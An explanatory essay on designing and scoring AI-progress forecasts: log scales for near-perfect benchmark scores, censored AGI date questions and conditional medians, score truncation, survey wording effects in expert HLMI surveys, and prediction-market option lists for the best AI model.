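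Forecasts also cluster near the maximum score. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) appears beside a forecast for the hard part of QuALITY, a reading test, in 2030. That forecast has a central estimate of 96.7% and an interval from 92.3% to 98.7%, which extends 4.4 points below the estimate but only 2 points above it. The two sides are nearly equal when measured as ratios of the shortfall from a perfect score, which is 2.3 times larger at the bottom than at the centre and 2.5 times larger at the centre than at the top.

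A log scale of the error rate fits such beliefs better. For a score $s$ between 0 and 1, the position on the scale is

$$-\log_{10}(1 - s)$$

| Score | Error rate | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1.0 |
| 98% | 2% | 1.7 |
| 99% | 1% | 2.0 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 3.0 |

The choice of scale changes how large a disagreement looks. For the best MATH score in 2024, AI experts in the XPT put their 95th percentile at 95%, while Steinhardt put his at 97.5%. These differ by 2.5 points, but a score of 97.5% means half as many errors as a score of 95%. In August 2023, the Metaculus crowd gave about a 15% chance to a score above 95% and a 7% chance to one above 97.5%.

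A percentage axis also restricts what people can enter on Metaculus. With a range from 0 to 100%, each cell covers half a percentage point and can hold at most 20% of the probability, so someone who is certain that a score will be above 99% can put at most 40% of their probability there.

If scores on a test could end up anywhere from near 0% to near 100%, as they could for ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, plotting the log odds of the score $s$, $\log_{10}[s/(1-s)]$, stretches both ends of the range. The step from 0.5% to 1% is then as wide as the step from 99% to 99.5%.

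Stretching the top of the scale also magnifies the effect of luck. On a test with 500 questions, a model with a true error rate of 1% makes five mistakes on average, but it could easily make three or seven. Those error rates, 0.6% and 1.4%, differ by more than a factor of two. GPT-6 Astra's scores with the adapter differed even more, at 99.9% with the "high" reasoning setting and 98.6% with the top setting. On a log scale of the shortfall, that gap is larger than the one between 90% and 99%, even though the model was the same and the setting with more reasoning scored lower. A perfect score has no position on the scale, so the range needs an open upper bound at some small error rate, perhaps the equivalent of half a question.

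The shortfall from 100% isn't always an error rate, either. On ARC-AGI-3, each level scores up to 115% for using fewer actions than people do, but the total is capped at 100%, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). With the adapter and the top reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 52% fewer actions on average. A later model that needed half as many actions as Astra could gain almost nothing in its total score. The improvement would still show up in a forecast of the number of actions, because that measure has no ceiling at human level.

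Scores on some tests are too close to the maximum for any scale to help. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published when the model was released, reports scores for the model of 98% on the mathematics test FrontierMath Tier 4 and 100% on ExploitBench. For a test like ExploitBench, the best question may be a date question asked before the test is solved, such as when a model will first reach 99%.

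## Date questions about artificial general intelligence and the end of the range

A date question about an AI milestone, unlike a question about next year's revenue, concerns an event that may happen after the range ends or never happen. This matters most for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, because forecasters' estimates of when it will arrive differ by decades.

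### Two questions with ranges of 180 years

Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) opened in January, and its *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) followed in August. The general-AI question requires a single system to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, assemble a model Ferrari, and score highly on MMLU and a set of programming problems. The "weakly general" question has easier tests.

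In August 2025, the range for the weak-AI question ran from March 2020 to 2200 and was open at both ends. The community put a 2.3% probability on dates after 2200 and 0.1% on dates before March 2020. Metaculus requires at least 0.1% beyond an open bound. The range for the general-AI question ended in December 2199, and the community put 1.4% on later dates. That question's page listed no probability below the range, so the lower bound was presumably closed.

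By February 2026, the general-AI page showed an axis from 2020 to 2079, according to a copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*. Metaculus may have shortened the range itself or only the part it displays. If it shortened the range, an unchanged forecast would lose about 55 Baseline points for an arrival in 2030, because the flat forecast would be harder to beat. The time axis is probably linear, since the date labels on the page's history chart are evenly spaced. If so, each of the 200 cells covers nearly 11 months on the longer range and three and a half months on the shorter one.

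The table shows how the medians moved, with the 25% and 75% quantiles in brackets where they are available.

| Copy of the page from | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | | January 2032 (July 2027 to April 2043) |
| February 2025 | | April 2030 (October 2026 to April 2038) |
| July 2025 | May 2027 (December 2025 to May 2030) | |
| August 2025 | April 2027 (January 2026 to June 2030) | July 2032 (November 2027 to December 2041) |
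| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 (October 2028 to June 2045) |
| February 2026 | | April 2033 |
| March 2026 | | September 2032 |
| About June 2026 | June 2028 (November 2026 to March 2032) | |
| July to October 2026 | September 2027 (September 2026 to November 2029) | November 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036) |

Both medians moved later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026, but these shifts are small compared with previous changes. In 2020 the general-AI median was about 50 years away, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts.

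The median date forecast for AGI drifts later even if nobody learns anything else, because each month without AGI rules out that month. But the general-AI median moved later by more than three years between February and October 2025, far too much for this effect to explain. Either forecasters changed their minds or different people were forecasting.

80,000 Hours also criticises the definition of general AI. It considers the robotics requirement too strict, because robots lag behind other AI, and the rest too loose, because a system could pass every test without being able to do most remote jobs. A late date may therefore mainly reflect when forecasters expect a robot to be able to assemble a model Ferrari.

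### A median off the axis

Suppose Dana thinks AGI has a steady *hazard* of 5% a year from January 2027. A hazard is the rate at which an event occurs, given that it hasn't occurred yet. Her probability that AGI arrives within $t$ years is

$$F(t) = 1 - e^{-0.05t}$$

The question's range ends in January 2040, 13 years later. Dana puts 48% inside the range and 52% past its open upper bound. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, the question resolves as "later than January 2040". That outcome is censored, so nobody can tell from the resolution whether AGI was a month or a century away.

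Dana's *unconditional median* is the time at which $F(t)$ reaches 50%, which is $\ln 2 / 0.05$, or 13.9 years. That is November 2040, just past the end of the range. A reader who sees only the curve inside the range might instead look for the point that splits its 48% in half. Dana's probability reaches half of that, 24%, after 5.5 years, in mid-2032. This is her *conditional median*, the median given that AGI arrives within the range.

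Dana thinks there is a 76% chance that AGI won't have arrived by mid-2032. The headline "Forecaster expects AGI by 2032" would therefore be badly misleading, because most readers would take it to mean that AGI is about as likely as not by then.

The conditional median also depends on where the question writer ends the range.

| Range ends in January | Dana's probability inside the range | Median given arrival inside the range |
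|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 33% | August 2030 |
| 2040 | 48% | June 2032 |
| 2050 | 68% | May 2035 |
| 2100 | 97% | May 2040 |

Her belief is the same in every row, but someone who compared the 2035 question with the 2100 question might conclude that forecasters had come to expect AGI a decade later.

A real survey shows the same gap. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the institute's repeated survey of AI experts and other groups. The institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, most panelists will agree that AGI exists, and then for the year in which this would happen if it did. The median expert gave an 80% probability. The conditional dates were 2039 for the 25% quantile, 2050 for the median and 2065 for the 75% quantile.

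The heading above these results gives 2050 as the experts' median date for AGI. The condition appears only in the text underneath, so anyone who quotes the heading alone will leave it out. Multiplying 80% by 50% gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The unconditional median is the date by which 62.5% of the conditional probability has accumulated, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. Interpolating between 2050 and 2065 puts it at around 2057. (This is approximate, because the median answers to two questions needn't come from the same person.)

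Even an unconditional median makes a poor headline by itself. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* was based on the weak-AI question, whose median in 2023 was January 2026. That median meant the community thought a later date was as likely as an earlier one, and the question was still open in the second half of 2026. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving two points on the distribution instead, such as a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Metaculus's latest general-AI forecast could fairly be summarized as a 25% chance by March 2028 and a 75% chance by October 2036.

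### Later and never

Eli agrees with Dana about every year up to 2040, but he thinks that if AGI hasn't arrived by then, some catastrophe or permanent obstacle will have stopped it for good. Like Dana, he puts 48% inside the range and 52% past the bound, so their forecasts on this question are identical and will always get the same score. Yet Dana gives AGI a 68% chance by 2050 and Eli gives it 48%, a difference that would matter a lot to anyone planning for the 2040s.

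Some forecasters give "never" a substantial probability. Samotsvety (2023), a forecasting group, put the chance that AGI ever arrives at 80% to 90%, which leaves 10% to 20% for "never". The group explained that a catastrophe might come first and permanently prevent AGI, and called the estimate very uncertain.

That leaves 10 to 20% for never, whereas the Metaculus community put only 1.4% on never and all dates after 2199 combined. The groups may disagree, but the scoring probably contributes to the difference. If a catastrophe destroys civilisation, nobody will resolve the question or score the forecasts. A forecaster who wants a high score can therefore ignore those futures and forecast the date as if civilisation were certain to survive. If forecasters do this, the Metaculus median is partly conditional on survival, although the page doesn't present it that way.

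An expected date is an average over possible dates, so it is undefined if there is any chance that the event never happens. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the Metaculus question with a range to 2100, showed an "expected" date of 2036 in April 2026, from just 23 traders. The market can calculate this date only because its range stops at 2100.

Quantiles don't have this problem, because a forecaster can answer "never" for the 90% quantile and still have a usable median. In 2026 the forecasting group Sentinel reported forecasts of an AI milestone whose latest 90% quantile included "never".

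### Zeros after an early resolution

A question about whether or when something will happen can end early, and its end date depends on the answer. This is a problem for a site that averages scores over time, as Metaculus has done since its *New scoring system* (2016), which it introduced to reward people for being right early and for longer.

The job-loss example from the first section shows how a forecaster could exploit this. Alex has a 20% chance of failing a performance review this week and losing the job immediately. If Alex passes, the chance of losing the job at the end of the year is 5%. The honest forecast is 24% this week and 5% for the other 51 weeks. The gaming strategy is to start at 99% and drop to 5% after a day, although Metaculus applies the 99% to the whole first week to simplify the calculation.

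| What happens | Chance | Honest score | Gaming score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex loses the job this week | 20% | −106 | +99 |
| Alex loses the job at the end of the year | 4% | −328 | −324 |
| Alex keeps the job | 76% | +92 | +80 |
| **Average** | | **+36** | **+68** |

An absurd forecast of 99% lowers the score very little if the question stays open all year, because it counts for only one week in 52, but it determines the whole score if the question resolves this week.

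When a question resolves early, Metaculus adds zeros for the remaining weeks, a rule called *score truncation*. Every week then has the same weight, whenever the question resolves. With the zeros included, the scores in the top row shrink to −2 and +2, and the honest forecast does better on average.

Date questions have the same weakness, and the gain from gaming them can be calculated. Let $p_i$ be the forecaster's probability for outcome $i$, and let $w_i$ be the weight that today's forecast will have in the final average if $i$ happens. She chooses reported probabilities $q_i$ to maximise

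$$\sum_i p_i\, w_i \ln q_i$$

The best choice is $q_i$ proportional to $p_i w_i$, which is honest only if all the weights are equal.

Suppose Dana's question had no truncation and the site averaged her yearly scores up to the year of arrival. Her 2027 forecast would make up her entire score if AGI arrived in 2027, half if it arrived in 2028, and a thirteenth if the question ran to 2040. Her best forecast in 2027 would put 28% on that year, though she believes the chance is 5%, and 23% past the end of the range, though she believes 52%. A site that scored this way would publish AGI forecasts that were much too early. With truncation, her 2027 forecast always makes up a thirteenth of her score, so she does best by reporting her beliefs.

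The zeros make scores on very long questions tiny. The weak-AI question is scheduled to close in January 2200. If it resolved on its latest median, in September 2027, it would have been open for 7.6 of its 180 years. A forecaster who averaged +100 over that time would score only +4. Forecasters who were badly wrong would also lose little, so forecasters have almost no reason to keep their forecasts up to date.

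Moving the closing date back to the moment of resolution would avoid the zeros, and Metaculus notes that forecasters often like this, but it would also bring back the gaming strategy. Metaculus allows retroactive closing only if the outcome doesn't depend on when the event happens, and ignores question text that calls for retroactive closing in other cases.

### Track records full of early arrivals

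Early resolution also distorts comparisons of forecasters. If people open many date questions at once and check the results a few years later, only the questions where the event came early will have resolved.

Suppose 100 unrelated AI milestones each have a true hazard of 5% a year from January 2027. Dana knows this and gives each one a median of November 2040. Eli is far too optimistic and assumes a hazard of 30% a year, which gives a median of April 2029. By January 2032, about 22 of the milestones will have happened, on average 2.4 years after the questions opened.

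All 22 will have come before Dana's median, by more than eleven years on average. A reviewer would conclude that she systematically underestimates AI, although her forecasts were perfect. Here are the expected log scores for their original forecasts, with density measured per year:

| Questions included | Dana | Eli |
|---|---|---|
| Only those resolved by January 2032 | −3.12 | −1.92 |
| All 100, with open questions scored on the probability placed after January 2032 | −0.88 | −1.59 |

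Eli easily beats Dana if the reviewer scores only the resolved questions. But Dana wins if the reviewer also scores the open questions as censored outcomes, which is possible before the last milestone arrives.

This makes some recent verdicts on AI forecasts harder to interpret. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI appears to have solved one of those in September 2026, and hundreds of other important open problems by October. The apparent error is 28 years, but in 2026 the only error that could have shown up in a median of 2054 was that it was too late. Assuming a constant hazard rate, that median implies about a 4% chance of arrival by September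 2026. If a survey covered 25 milestones with similar medians, we would expect about one to arrive that early by chance.

Most of Todd's other evidence is stronger because it concerns amounts at a fixed date. Todd forecast a score of 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and AI had reached 94% by September. Luck in choosing which questions to look at can't explain an error of that size. But some selection effect remains, because Todd was writing in October. By then, a forecast that was too low had already failed, while Todd's high forecast of $225 billion in annualised AI revenue by the end of the year could still come true.

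Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* handles the problem better, grading an older survey of AI researchers by listing both the milestones AI had reached and those it hadn't. One that it hadn't reached was providing phone banking services as well as a human, which the researchers' median forecast put in 2022. A list of only the resolved milestones would have left out this overoptimistic forecast.

### Ways to ask about distant dates

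The simplest remedy is a longer range. If Dana's question ran to 2100, her median would fall within the range and only 3% of her probability would lie beyond it. Her conditional and unconditional medians would then differ by six months instead of eight years. However, a longer range doesn't separate "later" from "never", and scores shrink if the closing date is extended along with the range. The two dates don't have to match. If the weak-AI question kept its range but closed to new forecasts in 2040, a forecaster would keep 38% of their average score after a resolution in September 2027, instead of 4%.

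A logarithmic time axis prevents most of the loss of detail. For example, a question with a range from 2027 to 2200 could set Metaculus's `zero_point` at 2022, five years before the range starts.

| | Linear axis | Log axis |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the axis before 2040 | 8% | 36% |
| Width of a cell in 2027 | 10 months | 1 month |
| Width of a cell in 2100 | 10 months | 17 months |

An axis with finer cells for earlier dates suits AGI questions because most people care more about the difference between 2028 and 2030 than between 2128 and 2130. But the finest cells cover the first few years, so they are useless if AGI hasn't arrived by 2035, although the cells for 2035 are still under three months wide. Changing the axis partway through the question would change the Baseline score for the same forecast, so opening a new question is probably better.

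Only a separate question can distinguish "never" from "later". "Will AGI ever arrive?" could not resolve No while civilisation survives. Metaculus warns against questions whose only realistic outcomes are Yes and annulment, because they bias forecasts towards Yes. The LEAP question avoids this with a deadline of 2100. Its 20% for "no" still includes both AGI in 2110 and no AGI at all, but that hardly matters for most purposes. Forecasters should see their answers to this question and the date question combined into unconditional dates, so that they can check whether they really believe there is a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

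Finally, a question writer can fix the year and ask for a probability. Dana's answers would be 14% by January 2030, 33% by January 2035 and 48% by January 2040. This format covers every outcome, because "not by 2035" is a complete answer. These questions still need score truncation, because they can resolve Yes before the deadline. They also make it easier to compile track records fairly, provided that the reviewer waits for the deadline and then counts every question, including those that resolved Yes years earlier.

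As with revenue thresholds, asking about several years is better than asking about one. People also tend to answer differently depending on whether a survey fixes the year or the probability. For AGI, a sensible combination is a date question with a log axis to 2100 and yes-or-no questions for 2030, 2035 and 2040. Anyone reporting the date forecast should give the out-of-range probability next to the median.

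## Asking AI researchers for a probability by a year or a year for a probability

Survey designers can fix the years and ask for the probability of human-level AI by each, or fix the probabilities and ask for the years. Someone with consistent beliefs describes the same cumulative distribution either way. For example, a researcher who gives human-level AI a steady hazard of 5% a year would put the chance at 39% within 10 years, 63% within 20 and 86% within 40. If the probabilities were fixed instead, the same researcher would answer 2 years for a 10% chance, 14 years for 50% and 46 years for 90%.

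AI researchers are less consistent. In a 2023 survey, the combined forecast of those who gave probabilities for fixed years reached 50% after 34 years, compared with 17 years for those who gave years for fixed probabilities.

### The gap in three surveys

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. They asked about *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), meaning machines that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

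The 2022 questionnaire (AI Impacts, 2022) told all respondents to assume that science continues without major negative disruption. The fixed-probabilities version asked "How many years until you expect" a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of HLMI existing. The fixed-years version asked "How likely is it that HLMI exists" in 10, 20 and 40 years. The surveys assigned the versions at random.

| Survey | Respondents | Combined date for a 50% chance | Effect of the wording |
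|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | Those who named years gave medians about 29% nearer |
| 2022 | About 700 | 2060 | Those who named years gave earlier dates |
| 2023 | 2,778, of whom 1,714 answered this question | 2047 | 17 years for those who named years, 34 for those who gave probabilities |

The 2016 figure comes from a regression in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) that adjusted for respondents' region, seniority and other traits. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 49% nearer. Grace (2022) wrote that the effect had looked very robust in 2016 and appeared again in 2022.

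*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the 2023 results. The 17-year gap between the wordings is larger than the 13 years by which the combined date moved between 2022 and 2023. But both surveys combined the two wordings, and even the later 2023 median was nearer than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years, so expectations did move.

Zhang and colleagues also used both wordings in 2019. Their *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gives a combined date of 2060 from 289 researchers. They changed the definition of HLMI, so AI Impacts warns in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) against comparing much of their data directly with data from the other surveys.

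### From three answers to one date

Each respondent gives three points on a cumulative distribution. Grace and colleagues fit these points with a *gamma distribution*, a curve for waiting times that starts at zero and can have a long upper tail. The curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it usually can't pass through all three points exactly, and the researchers choose the one with the smallest squared errors.

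If a respondent answers 10%, 30% and 60% for 10, 20 and 40 years, the gamma curve fitted to those answers has a median of about 32 years. For answers of 5%, 15% and 35%, the median is roughly 56 years, although the respondent hasn't said when the chance reaches 50%, or whether it ever does. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that HLMI never arrives could also answer 5%, 15% and 35%, but a gamma curve always rises to 100% eventually.

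Some people wrote "never" or "infinity" on the fixed-probabilities form. The researchers replaced these answers with 100 million years and found that the exact number made no difference.

The researchers combine the responses by averaging the heights of all the curves at each year, giving the two wordings equal weight. The combined curve crosses 50% in 2047. If the survey had used only one wording, the published date would have been about 2040 or 2057, depending on the wording. Grace and colleagues say they don't know which wording is more accurate, so equal weighting is reasonable. But if one wording distorts people's answers, the average keeps part of the distortion.

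The width of the merged curve also combines each researcher's own uncertainty, disagreement between researchers and the effect of question wording, and the curve doesn't show how much each contributes. The published confidence intervals don't separate them either. They narrowed in 2023 because the sample was larger, but a larger sample only makes the estimate of the average across the two wordings more precise. It doesn't reduce the gap between the answers to each wording.

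### Why the wording might matter

Because respondents were randomly assigned, the gap is very unlikely to come from different beliefs in the two groups. The question format probably causes it, but the surveys don't show how.

The years on the form may act as *anchors*, numbers that pull estimates towards them. A pull towards the last year, 40, could move a median from 17 years to 34, but a pull towards the middle year, 20, could not do so by itself. People may also treat the first year listed as "soon" and give it a low probability without thinking much about the number.

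The probabilities may also act as an anchor, because a form that asks when the chance will reach 50% and 90% suggests that it will reach both. People may then leave out their doubt that HLMI will ever arrive. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 70% chance that it will and, if it does, expects it in about 17 years. She may write 17, the conditional median from the previous section, next to "50%", although her probability for that date is 35%. On the fixed-years form she might answer 23%, 39% and 56%, which implies a median of about 31 years. If enough people left out this doubt when giving dates, that could produce nearly the whole gap.

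Rounding is a weaker explanation. Dana might round her probabilities to 40%, 65% and 85%, or her years to 2, 15 and 45, but either change would move her median by only about a year. Rounding could double a median only if it moved most people's answers in the same direction.

Another possibility is that people find distant dates hard to imagine. If 80 years away feels much like 40, someone who has to name a year may choose one that is too early. The fixed-years form avoids this because it supplies the dates.

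This last explanation predicts a large gap for distant milestones and almost none for close ones. In 2016, however, the wording affected all the prediction questions, and researchers expected 20 of the 32 narrower milestones within ten years. Difficulty with distant dates is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap. An anchor at 40 or 50 years would instead delay forecasts most for close milestones and might bring forward those for very distant ones. The 2023 survey has around 250 answers for each of 39 tasks, which makes it suitable for comparing these patterns.

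Some respondents may also have misread the fixed-years form. In 2023, 196 participants gave probabilities that fell over time, which is impossible for a cumulative chance. Seven of them gave answers that added up to 100%, as if the years were separate options. The researchers removed these answers, but they would have kept any in which the same mistake produced rising probabilities. For example, someone who means cumulative chances of 10%, 30% and 60% but reports the chance for each interval would write 10%, 20% and 30%, which would move the fitted median from about 32 years to more than 80.

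Separating the two kinds of anchoring would take a new experiment. Researchers could ask some people for probabilities at 5, 10 and 20 years and others at 20, 40 and 80, and similarly vary the probabilities shown to people who are asked for a year. They could also ask everyone whether HLMI will ever arrive. The existing surveys gave each person only one wording, so they can't show how often the same person would give conflicting answers to the two.

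Checking forecasts against milestones that have since been reached may eventually show which wording produces more accurate answers. As with any track record of dates, the comparison has to include the milestones that have not yet been reached.

### Human-level AI and the automation of all jobs

Forecasts in these surveys differed much more between milestones than between answer formats. The researchers asked another group about *full automation of labour*, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In 2023, the 774 people who answered gave a combined date of 2116 for a 50% chance, compared with 2047 for HLMI. The gap was wider in 2022, when the dates were 2164 and 2060.

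This is odd, because a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Both questions came in fixed-years and fixed-probabilities versions, so the format can't explain the difference. But only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue undisrupted, and only the labour question came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons and other specific occupations. Grace and colleagues suggest that people may also have thought more about physical work, or about whether employers would adopt the machines, but they don't know which explanation is right.

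### The Millennium Prize question

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave AI a 50% chance of solving problems of this kind by 2050.

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked 277 experts for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one by 2027, 2030 and 2040. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median answers were 10%, 20% and 60%. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave 10% or less and a quarter gave 50% or more.

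A solution came within a year of the survey. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an internal AI system's proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, and a version of the proof in the proof-checking language Lean. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that on November 20 Levent Alpöge announced a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, which is about the distribution of prime numbers, and that independent mathematicians confirmed the Lean version the next day.

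The two cases fall under different parts of LEAP's wording. OpenAI's system produced its proof, so AI solved that problem. Alpöge guided the search for the Riemann proof and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Claude's role is closer to substantial assistance. One panelist noted that the criteria require a contribution "likely not producible without AI", which is harder to judge for a collaboration.

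LEAP does not appear to have resolved the question yet. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that LEAP prefers to resolve questions using reputable data or independent research with expert input, and that it scores probabilities with the Brier score.

| Deadline | Median forecast | Brier and log score if Yes | Brier and log score if No |
|---|---|---|---|
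| 2027 | 10% | 0.81 and −2.30 | 0.01 and −0.11 |
| 2030 | 20% | 0.64 and −1.61 | 0.04 and −0.22 |
| 2040 | 60% | 0.16 and −0.51 | 0.36 and −0.92 |

The question most naturally resolves Yes for all three dates, because it asks about solving a problem, not winning the prize. But many experts with low forecasts cited the prize rules, which require at least two years between publication and an award. The only award so far took more than seven years. If the question required an award, 2027 would resolve No, and 2030 could resolve either way. OpenAI has said it won't claim the prize, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

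A Brier score of 0.64 is bad, but one such result doesn't show that the panel was badly calibrated, since events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five. The panel's FrontierMath forecast is further evidence that it underestimated AI in mathematics. The median expert expected a score of 75% by 2030, well below the 94% that Todd reported for September 2026. But these two results, like those for MATH and MMLU, aren't independent.

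### What a date forecast would have earned

The 2030 answer records only how much probability an expert put before the deadline. Suppose Dana, Eli and a third forecaster, Fay, each give a 20% chance of a solution within five years. Dana spreads that 20% evenly over the five years and expects a solution in the following five if none has arrived by then. Eli agrees about the first five years but spreads the other 80% over the next 50. Fay spreads the 80% as Eli does but puts her whole 20% in the first two years. The solution arrives after one year.

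| Forecaster | Brier score, "within five years?" | Log score, date question (higher is better) | CRPS in years (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 0.64 | −3.22 | 4.2 |
| Eli | 0.64 | −3.22 | 13.8 |
| Fay | 0.64 | −2.30 | 13.3 |

The log score rewards Fay for concentrating her probability around the right date. CRPS rewards Dana because most of her remaining probability was only a few years too late. The yes-or-no question doesn't distinguish between the three forecasts. LEAP's 2027 and 2040 deadlines recover some of this detail, but they don't show what an expert believed about the years after 2040.

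A real date question would have recorded less than this example suggests. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) has a range from 2030 to 2070, with open bounds that let forecasters put probability on earlier or later dates. In January 2025, the Metaculus community gave a 39.3% probability to dates before 2030, with a median of December 2033. By around mid-2026, shortly before the Navier–Stokes proof, that probability had fallen to 26.5% and the median had moved to December 2035. Only 17 people had made forecasts.

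The Metaculus terms are stricter than LEAP's because they require the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. If that happens before 2030, the outcome will be censored, so probability placed on 2026 will score no higher than probability placed on late 2029.

A forecast of 26.5% would earn a Baseline score of +83, before averaging over time, with the 5% reference for out-of-range outcomes. The same 26.5% on the yes-or-no question "Will it happen before 2030?" would score −92, because chance there is 50%.

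## Listing the companies that could have the best AI model

The answer to "Which company will have the best AI model next month?" is a name, so the question writer has to list candidates rather than set a range or threshold. A bad list can leave the question with no correct answer, and even a good list affects scores and probably forecasts.

Every month, traders on Polymarket and Kalshi, two real-money prediction markets, bet on which company will have the best AI model. "Best" means first on the text leaderboard run by Arena, a site where users compare models' responses.

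### A resolved example

Polymarket's market for the end of October 2025, which appears on Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of October?*, had 23 options. Twelve were companies: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Moonshot, OpenAI, Tencent, xAI and Z.ai. Ten were placeholders, "Company A" to "Company J", and the last was "Other". Google won the market, which was to go to the company whose model had the highest Arena score at noon Eastern time on 31 October, with "style control" (an adjustment for the length and formatting of answers) off. A tie would go to the first company in alphabetical order, so Google would beat xAI.

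Exactly one option on such a list has to come true, but without a catch-all such as "Other", there may be no correct option. Kalshi's version lists individual models, but not every model that might win. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026) gives results for 15 months, and in three of them (July, September and October 2026), every contract Kalshi had listed settled No. A forecaster who had divided 100% among the listed models in any of those three months would have given the actual outcome 0%.

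Lists of models also go out of date faster than lists of companies. Google launched Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, and six days later it was third on the leaderboard, behind two other Google models. If Neon had moved into first place, a Kalshi bet on the previous leader would have lost, but a Polymarket bet on Google would still have won.

Two options can also come true at once. Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi were both declared winners at the 2024 World Blitz Chess Championship, but Polymarket could pay out on only one of them (Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, 2025). ChainSecurity's *Polymarket NegRiskAdapter Audit* describes an emergency procedure that lets approved accounts step in if several linked contracts, or none, resolve Yes.

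Models can tie on Arena, which gives them the same rank when their scores are too close to separate statistically. The rules below come from Accrue, DeFi Rate, Kalshi's *TOPAI* contract terms and a Manifold market, *Which AI will be the best at the end of 2025?*

| Market | What happens in a tie |
|---|---|
| Polymarket, October 2025 | First in alphabetical order wins |
| Polymarket, December 2026 | Higher unrounded score wins, then alphabetical order |
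| Kalshi, *TOPAI* terms | Neither wins |
| Kalshi, December 2026 | Higher score wins, then more votes, then earlier release |
| Manifold, 2025 | Each resolves 50% |

The *TOPAI* rule is the only one here that can leave a list without a winner. Under a literal reading, even a company whose own two models tied for first would not win.

### When a new company appears

An "Other" option can hide serious contenders. On 3 January 2025, Polymarket's traders gave Google's Gemini 83%, ChatGPT 13% and "Other" 2%. Mousterou (2025) noted that "Other" might include Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. By October, DeepSeek and Alibaba were listed separately.

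The placeholders let Polymarket add a company during trading. Polymarket's *Negative Risk Markets* explains that when a new contender emerges, one placeholder takes its name and "Other" stops covering it. For example, the placeholder "Model A" became muse-spark in an April 2026 market on individual models, Accrue's *Best AI model on April 17 style control off*.

This can make traders lose money even when they correctly predict that a newcomer will win. Suppose Dana buys "Other" at 4 cents a share because she expects a particular start-up to win. The start-up releases a strong model, Polymarket gives it the "Company A" slot, and it wins, but Dana's shares are worthless. Polymarket advises traders to avoid "Other" for this reason, so the price of "Other" is a poor guide to the chance of a surprise winner.

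Struct's *Best AI model on June 20* (2026) shows a market with the opposite rule, where no new options could be added and every unlisted model stayed in "Other". Dana would have been paid under this rule, but traders couldn't have bet on one newcomer against another.

A platform that scores forecasts can avoid both problems by adding the new company as an option and scoring earlier forecasts on the probability they gave to "Other", which included the company at the time. Scoring them as if they had given the company 0% would be unfair. If Dana had given "Other" 10% on a list of five options, her Baseline score for the period before the company was added would be −43.

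### One question or several

Before Metaculus had multiple-choice questions, it used *question groups*, which are sets of binary questions, for topics like this. Forecasters can skip some of the questions in a group, and the median forecasts don't have to sum to 100%. In a multiple-choice question, a button rescales a forecaster's probabilities so they sum to 100%.

Metaculus also scores the two formats differently. It scores a multiple-choice forecast only on the option that resolves Yes, but it scores every question in a group. For example, Eli and Fay both forecast which of eight companies will win. Eli gives the eventual winner 40% and divides the rest equally. Fay knows nothing about AI and gives every company 12.5%.

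| | Baseline score, one multiple-choice question | Average Baseline score, eight binary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Eli | +56 | +72 |
| Fay | 0 | +46 |

Fay scores well on the group because seven of the eight questions resolve No, and she gave No an 87.5% probability on each. A track record full of such groups would look good even if the forecasters knew very little.

Multiple-choice scores have a milder version of the same problem. For a forecaster who gives the correct option a probability $p$ on a list of $N$ options, Metaculus's formula simplifies to

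$$\text{Baseline} = 100 \times \left(1 + \frac{\ln p}{\ln N}\right)$$

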